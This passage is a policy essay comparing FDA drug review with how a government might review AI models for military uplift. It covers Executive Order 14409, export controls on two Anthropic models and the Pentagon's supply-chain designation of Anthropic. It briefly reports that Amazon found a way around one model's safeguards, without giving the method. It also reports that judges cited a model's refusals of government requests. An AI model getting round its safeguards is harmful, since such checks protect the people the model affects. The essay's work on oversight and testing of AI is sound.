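
The 13-month study had found no significant difference on the primary endpoint (*Pharmacia/Pfizer Celebrex*, in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet). Hawkey (2001), in *Journals should see original protocols for clinical trials*, pointed out that researchers had shown the data at meetings for six months before publication, and thought *JAMA* and its reviewers deserved more of the blame. But the gastroenterologist who wrote a favourable editorial for *JAMA* had seen only six months of data, and learned the rest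 in February 2001 as a member of the FDA's advisory committee. The researchers denied misleading him or anyone else (Gottlieb, 2001, *Researchers deny any attempt to mislead the public over JAMA article*).

The FDA put its review online in early 2001. Therapeutics Letter, a bulletin for doctors that had just summarised the published version, told its readers that the full data led to a different interpretation. Most doctors probably never saw either document. Jüni and colleagues report that buyers ordered about 30,000 reprints of the *JAMA* article, and that 169 other papers had cited it. Most of the 58 doctors at a workshop in Bern in December 2001 did not know that the trial was seriously biased. The review kept the stomach warning on Celebrex's label, but it had much less effect on what doctors believed.

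### What the agency takes on trust

FDA reviewers can recalculate every result in an application without discovering that the underlying data are false. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected about 1 percent of clinical trial sites over six years. Inspectors concentrate on the trials that matter most to an application and on clinics that enrolled many patients or reported odd results, so they find more problems than random visits would. But they mostly check whether a clinic's paperwork is accurate, and they can't watch the examinations that doctors have already done.

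Reviewers also can't answer a safety question if the company's trial was too small to answer it. Witter concluded that CLASS did not suggest a large effect of celecoxib on heart deaths, but that it could not exclude a smaller effect on heart problems. The FDA did not approve a label change based on a dedicated heart-safety trial until 2018, about two decades after the drug went on sale. According to the FDA's *CDER Statement* (2018), that trial found the lowest dose of celecoxib similar in heart safety to moderate doses of ibuprofen and naproxen.

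### Fees and deadlines

Drug companies help pay for FDA reviews of their own drugs. Under a 1992 law, the FDA collects fees from them and in return promises to work faster. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The agency's goal was to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. In 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, and in recent years they have covered about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

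A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, so the fee does not buy an approval. The more serious concern is that Congress has to renew the fee law every five years, and the agency first negotiates the terms, including the FDA's review deadlines, with the industry.

Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, has also studied the FDA's review deadlines. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, meaning withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the strongest the agency requires on a label. The paper originally reported rates of 14 percent for drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent for the others.

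The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings, said the agency's records had missed many more, and put his data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports corrected rates of 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226. The risk ratio is still about 3, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 6.5.

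The study can't show that haste caused the problems, because a drug with worrying side effects is likely to keep reviewers busy until the deadline and is also more likely to need a warning later. The two sides also disagree about how many new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. An FDA official said the vast majority do, but Carpenter counted only 88 of 314, apparently because they defined "just before" differently.

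Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used data covering a longer period than Carpenter's earlier work. They found that FDA decisions pile up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before a deadline had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that deadlines do the most harm to the final steps of review, when the agency should be working out a drug's label and how to manage its risks. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, one of whom was an FDA economist, contested the analysis.

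Review deadlines probably do some harm, though nobody appears to have measured how much. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, thought that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as quick without the added risk. They did not call for a return to open-ended reviews.

### Aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. In October, with more data, the company announced that one of them had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points (22 percent) less than those on placebo on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In the other trial, high-dose patients declined very slightly more than those on placebo.

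FDA staff and Biogen worked on the data together. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against the drug, reports that congressional investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in the year starting July 2019. At least 40 of these were meetings of a joint working group.

The FDA and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Normally each side writes its own, so the committee can compare the company's case with the agency's assessment. The FDA's statistical reviewer disagreed with the favourable assessment, and the committee received his objections too. The committee met in November 2020 and voted on four questions.

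| Question, shortened | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the successful trial, by itself, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the data, is it reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

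The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway. It used accelerated approval, which lets the agency approve drugs for serious diseases based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In this case the measure was the amount of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency had not asked the committee about that route, and three committee members resigned.

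After an 18-month investigation, the staffs of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce called the FDA's approval process for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm "rife with irregularities" (*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, 2022). They also concluded that the process had departed from the FDA's own guidance and procedures in significant respects (Fox Business, *FDA approval of Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm 'rife with irregularities,' House report says*). Biogen had estimated that the drug could earn up to $18 billion a year. The company responded that it stood by the integrity of its actions (Becker's Hospital Review, *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*). The FDA said that it often interacts with companies during reviews.

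The FDA's answer is partly fair, since reviewers have to talk to a company to understand its data, and Alzheimer's patients had waited almost two decades for a new drug. But an official who has spent a year helping a company interpret its trials will find it hard to judge the result as an outsider would. And because the FDA and the company wrote the briefing document together, the committee had no separate account from the agency.

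In both the Celebrex and the aducanumab reviews, FDA staff found the weakness in the company's evidence. Their finding determined what the Celebrex label said, but senior officials approved aducanumab despite the statistician's objections and the advisory committee's votes. Because both were public, other institutions could act on them. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

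### Is the FDA too strict?

Many economists and patient groups criticise the FDA for the opposite fault, being too cautious. If it approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and officials have to explain themselves to Congress, but if it delays a good one, patients die without anyone knowing that the drug would have saved them. An agency that wants to avoid scandal will therefore tend to ask for too much evidence.

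Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate how much evidence the FDA should require. They looked for the false-positive rate that would minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and refusing good ones, using US figures for the death and disability that each disease causes.

The usual false-positive rate for a single trial, meaning the chance that an ineffective drug passes, is 2.5 percent. One analysis put the best rate at about 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly on average, the best rate was below 2 percent, so by that estimate the FDA is too lenient there. Vaccaro and colleagues weigh false positives against false negatives in a similar way for uplift tests.

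Defenders of the current standard answer that promising early results are a poor guide to whether a product is safe and effective. In 2017 the FDA published 22 cases in which a drug, vaccine or device looked promising in mid-stage trials but proved ineffective, unsafe or both in larger ones. A lenient approval also gives the company less reason to run a better trial, and Biogen abandoned its follow-up study of aducanumab when it gave up the drug. On speed, Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA generally finished its reviews sooner than the European and Canadian regulators.

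The critics have the better argument for fatal diseases without treatments, where patients have little to lose, and the FDA already accepts part of it through accelerated approval. But the calculation depends on sound trial results. If a company chose the endpoint or the cut-off date to suit its drug, the real false-positive rate is higher than the official one, and loosening the standard would increase an error nobody has measured.

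### Changes since 2025

In spring 2025 the US health department cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors, but those employees rely on others to organise meetings, manage data and arrange travel. The review deadlines did not change, so the agency has gone in the opposite direction from what Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended.

In June 2025 the FDA also announced vouchers that promise a decision within one or two months, instead of ten to twelve, for drugs that serve national priorities. Some vouchers went to companies that had just agreed with the White House to lower their prices. A lower price is good for patients but has no bearing on whether a drug works, and reviewers may find it harder to refuse a drug that the government has publicly favored. If Carpenter is right about deadlines, a review of one or two months is also riskier than the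 usual review.

The two-trial norm has been weakening since 1997, when the law began allowing the FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. The agency has often done so for cancer and rare diseases. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its vaccine chief, Vinay Prasad, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would become the default. They argued that a single well-designed trial, together with modern knowledge of how a drug acts in the body, can be as convincing as two.

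One large trial may well be better than two small ones. The FDA could also offset the risk of accepting one trial instead of two by requiring a result that is much less likely to arise by chance. Without that stricter standard, a company that runs five trials of a useless drug has about a one in eight chance of at least one success, compared with about one in 170 for at least two. Reviewers who accept a single trial therefore need to know how many others the company ran and what happened in them.

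The FDA has become more open about its refusals to approve drugs. It used to treat complete response letters, which explain these refusals, as confidential, so the public usually learned of a refusal from the company. For a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases, which they could do only because they worked at the FDA. The press releases covered about 14 percent of the statements in the letters, and in 11 cases the company had issued no press release. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 past letters, and in September it promised to release new ones soon after sending them. Investors and doctors can now compare a company's explanation of a refusal with the agency's.

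## Could a government body review military uplift as the FDA reviews drugs?

As of December 2026, no government body reviews military uplift as the FDA reviews drugs. American officials can examine some AI models before release, but only for hacking ability and only if the developer agrees. The officials who know most about warfare work for the department that buys the models.

### Does AI meet the conditions that drugs met?

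Carpenter and Ezell considered catastrophic risks in general when they asked whether AI meets the conditions that made drug approval work. Military uplift meets some of those conditions better than catastrophic risks in general do, and others worse.

A regulator needs a stable product to approve. The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Models keep changing, and Carpenter and Ezell note that nobody has settled how different a model must be to count as a new one. A military contract could partly solve this, because the customer can insist on one fixed version and test it.

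A failed drug also does little harm if it is never sold, but an unreleased model can be stolen. A thief who copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the whole product. A rival army would gain as much from stolen weights as from a licence, so a regulator that reviewed models only just before release might act too late. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a regulator would also have to approve large training runs.

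The regulator must also be able to identify the firms and monitor their work. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the owners of the huge data centres this requires could report large training runs. Monitoring what the firms do is harder. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and that AI developers face no comparable oversight.

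AI has no well-established warning signs like the liver damage that toxicologists look for in drugs. Carpenter and Ezell consider this and the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI. People who design tests tend to include only the disasters they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Conventional military uplift is probably easier to measure than catastrophic risk, because armies have long graded plans and exercises. They have much less experience judging how a given uplift would change a war.

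The Pentagon could help enforce testing, as insurers do for drugs, by refusing to buy untested models. That would not stop a developer from selling to a foreign army, or an armed group from using a model made abroad. Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

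Drug companies also have a reason to deal honestly with the FDA, because they earn most from their newest products and will need the agency's approval again. An AI developer has to keep dealing with the Pentagon too, but as a seller, so its reason to behave well is to please a customer.

Drug approval developed slowly, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. The American drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from sale, but the government could not veto new drugs until 1938. European regulators were long more lenient than the FDA, but they moved towards its standards. A weak scheme can therefore grow into a strong one. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that this gradual approach may fail for the worst risks, because a country may find it hard to recover from the disaster that prompts it to regulate.

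### The case for copying the FDA, and the case against

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that a government agency should license the most capable models. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime".

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed a detailed version of FDA-style review for AI in *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe. Regulators would see the evidence directly and could stop a model at approval gates. Compulsory fees on the industry would help pay for the regulators.

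*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that the FDA is valuable both for stopping dangerous products and for making companies produce information. Before 1962, companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked, and the public often had no good evidence of whether they did. The argument applies well to military uplift, because a reviewer who asked only whether a model was dangerous would have no reason to check whether the developer's sales claims were true.

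Libertarian critics argue that liability suits and self-regulation can deal with harms from AI. Carpenter and Ezell reply that medicine has both alongside drug approval. Liability is also unusually weak for military products. American courts often protect contractors that built equipment to specifications the government approved, and soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries in service.

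Critics also object that requiring approval protects large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This is a serious objection to licensing every model, but a weaker one to reviewing only the few models that developers want to sell to armed forces, because those developers already go through a demanding procurement process.

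If a military reviewer delayed a good planning tool, soldiers would have to do without it while an enemy might already have one. The reviewer would therefore face strong pressure to decide quickly, and the FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that this pressure could do some harm.

### Five powers and who holds them

The nearest thing to a federal review of AI models comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials must build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up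 to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

The table compares the FDA's main powers with the closest thing any American or British body has for military uplift.

| FDA power | Closest equivalent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a product | Commerce Department export controls | They restrict access by foreigners, not by American customers |
| Set the standard of proof | The NSA's classified threshold | It covers only cyber, and the developer does not have to prove anything |
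| Demand raw data | Voluntary agreements with government testing institutes | They give access to models, with no legal right to a developer's test records |
| Repeat the analysis | Tests that officials run on a model the developer lends them | The executive order allows 30 days at most |
| Publish reasons | Some test results from the UK AI Security Institute | The institute makes no approval decisions to explain |

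### The power to refuse

Executive Order 14409 explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the government used other means to get two models taken out of service.

On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote privately to Anthropic, requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, wherever they lived, could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic disabled both models in response. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the methods "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

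The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In return, Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on standards and releases for future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

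The episode shows that the government can stop a model quickly, but this power is a poor substitute for the FDA's veto. Fable was already on sale, the worry was about cyberattacks, and lawyers questioned whether export controls could regulate access to a model. Because the controls apply to foreigners, they might not stop a developer from selling a model only to American customers, including the Pentagon.

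At about the same time, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he did not like the government "picking the customers". That is consistent with his 2023 request for a licensing agency, since the FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug but does not choose the patients.

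The European Commission's powers look more like the FDA's. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw one. But the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could examine whether the public version of a model helps with biological weapons, but the Act would not cover a version built only for an army.

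U.S. states can require developers to publish reports or hire auditors, but they cannot regulate how the federal government uses what it buys. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law's definition of such risks covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

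On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document is not binding, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It names dangers including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but not conventional military uplift. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

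The bill in Congress closest to FDA drug review is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists another bill that would require tests before release, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse.

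The administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation. In October it set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

### The standard of proof

Unlike drug law, Executive Order 14409 does not put the burden of proof on the company. A model counts as covered only if the NSA finds that it crosses the threshold. A weak test would therefore leave the model uncovered, so the company benefits from a null result under the order, as it does in a safety report.

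Developers also cannot plan around a threshold they may not know, since officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the assessment methods secret, as export controls long did with encryption. A company could look up the key length at which its software needed a licence, while the government's methods for assessing it stayed classified.

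The same division would work for military uplift. The government could announce that doubling the success rate in operational planning triggers a review, and keep the exercises secret. A public threshold would also make it harder for officials to relax the standard for a company they favoured.

Other bodies set standards without the power to enforce them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance and tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The department's main job is to promote American business, so the center may find it awkward to delay a leading American product. Under the White House accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a single testing method or a common government-appointed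 auditor.

### Raw data and repeat analysis

Executive Order 14409 provides for access to the model, whereas the FDA gets the company's trial records. Access to the model is better in one way, because officials can test it however they like, while the FDA cannot see what would have happened under a different trial plan.

The access is short. A draft of the order in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not into 30. The registered planners' test needs 440 officers. At 40 officers a day, it would take 11 working days, so it would fit into 30 days if the Pentagon had recruited the officers beforehand. Thirty days would be too short to measure how much more planners gain after months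 of practice with the model.

Officials could easily run a benchmark within 30 days, but it would not measure uplift. To recheck the developer's own uplift test, they would also need the test's detailed records, and the order does not entitle them to any. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the scheme may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and attack tests. The answers could informally give officials some of the information they need.

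Anthropic and OpenAI earlier agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also depends on agreements with developers. Since 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. A developer can therefore give government weapons experts access to a model without publishing the results, but this arrangement was also voluntary.

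A developer can decline to join any such arrangement or leave it later. The Congressional Research Service lists this as one of the order's potential gaps, along with criteria that cover too few models and a review too short to find the risks.

### Reasons in public

The FDA publishes its reviewers' reports on new drugs, which is how outsiders learned about the later months of the CLASS trial and the statistician's objections to aducanumab. De Mooy reports that the White House intends to keep its AI review framework secret. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers.

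Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of test problems would help attackers and developers could train their models on it. But these reasons don't apply to the rules of the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. Smaller companies have to guess at rules that large companies have read and can prepare for.

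Secrecy also slows the learning that Carpenter and Ezell hope for. European regulators could copy the FDA because they could see what it did. If officials can stop a model with a private letter, and its approval can be announced in a post on X, other governments and future officials have little to copy or correct.

### The reviewer is also the customer

The FDA does not use the drugs it reviews and gains nothing from a company's sales, whereas the Pentagon is both the best-informed judge of military uplift and the main American customer for it. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it is a likely user of the hacking tools that the executive order asks it to judge.

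A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how a customer can treat a supplier that limits how its product is used. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack targets without human intervention.

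Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He issued the formal determination four days later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The label lets the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

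Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under a defence procurement law was invalid, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. At the end of September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

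The government argued that Anthropic could manipulate its software. It had dropped the claim that the company could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited times when the model had refused government requests, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. They rejected the company's argument that the law applies only to suppliers with malicious intent, and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view.

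The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier could change or switch off a tool that a commander relies on in a war because it disagrees with the mission. But every developer trains its own models and sends out updates, so the majority's reasoning could apply to all of them. Anthropic differed from the others by insisting on limits.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says Defense Secretary Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A week later, 17 former national security officials argued in a supporting brief that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it. The officials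 served under presidents of both parties, but the best-known among them held their top posts under Democrats.

On 18 November the government urged the court not to rehear the case, saying it raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The court had not announced a decision by the start of December, so the designation under the supply-chain law still stood.

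The case is relevant to who should test models for uplift, although it did not depend on such a test, because a customer may see a model's refusals as a defect when a safety reviewer wants them. The former officials warned that no company can keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". A developer that disagreed with the Pentagon's verdict on its model would have to consider the risk of such a designation before objecting.

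A civilian regulator can review products that armed forces buy, as the FDA does with military vaccines. In October 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon's compulsory anthrax vaccinations because the FDA had not followed proper procedure when it certified the vaccine against inhaled anthrax. The Pentagon badly wanted the vaccine, but the FDA was responsible for judging whether it worked, and the Pentagon could not make vaccination compulsory again until the FDA had completed the required procedure.

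No civilian agency has the standing on military planning that the FDA has on drugs. The FDA can judge an anthrax vaccine because the body's response to it is a medical question. Military officers are the ones qualified to judge a plan for an offensive, and nearly all of them work or have worked for the military, which is the customer.

### Assessors the developers do not pay

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. Its proposal, by Mingyan Liu, would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These organisations, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE,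 work for the government under long-term contracts.

The centres have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and some have worked with the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, an arrangement Liu compares to the government's scheme for approving cloud computing services. She accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable.

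The proposal concerns cyber tests, but the same centres could assess military uplift. The Institute for Defense Analyses has long helped the Pentagon design weapons tests and analyse the results, which is close to what an uplift trial requires. Using these centres would largely remove the developer's influence over the analysis. It would do less to limit the influence of the Pentagon, the customer, because the centres depend on it for contracts and so have a reason not to embarrass it. The Pentagon would also choose which centres to appoint.

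The proposal would work better if the centres also reported to someone outside the Pentagon. Congress could receive their findings at the same time as the Pentagon, and the custodian of a sealed registry could check whether the centres had followed the registered plan.

### An independent tester inside the Pentagon

Congress faced this problem in the early 1980s, when members worried that the armed services were testing their own weapons too gently because each service wanted the weapons it had ordered. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. A major weapon normally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic combat conditions.

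The office does not manage weapons programmes, so it has no product to defend. It also tests equipment with ordinary troops, which is a better way to measure uplift than a benchmark. For an AI planning tool, it could give the model to some staffs and not others, grade their plans blind, and send the result to Congress before the Pentagon bought the tool on a large scale.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. The law still requires the office to do its main job, but with half the staff it has less capacity to review AI models that change several times a year.

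The July 2025 agreements with AI developers may also fall outside its normal work, because they pay for prototypes and the production rule applies to major weapons programmes. The director can choose to oversee other programmes, so a first test would not need a new law, though a law would make it harder for a later secretary to cancel the work.

Even a fully staffed test office would tell its customer only whether a model helps American forces. It would have no say over a developer's decision to sell the same model to the public. That decision would need a civilian reviewer with the power to refuse, and the two would have to share classified results so that the reviewer knew how large the uplift was.
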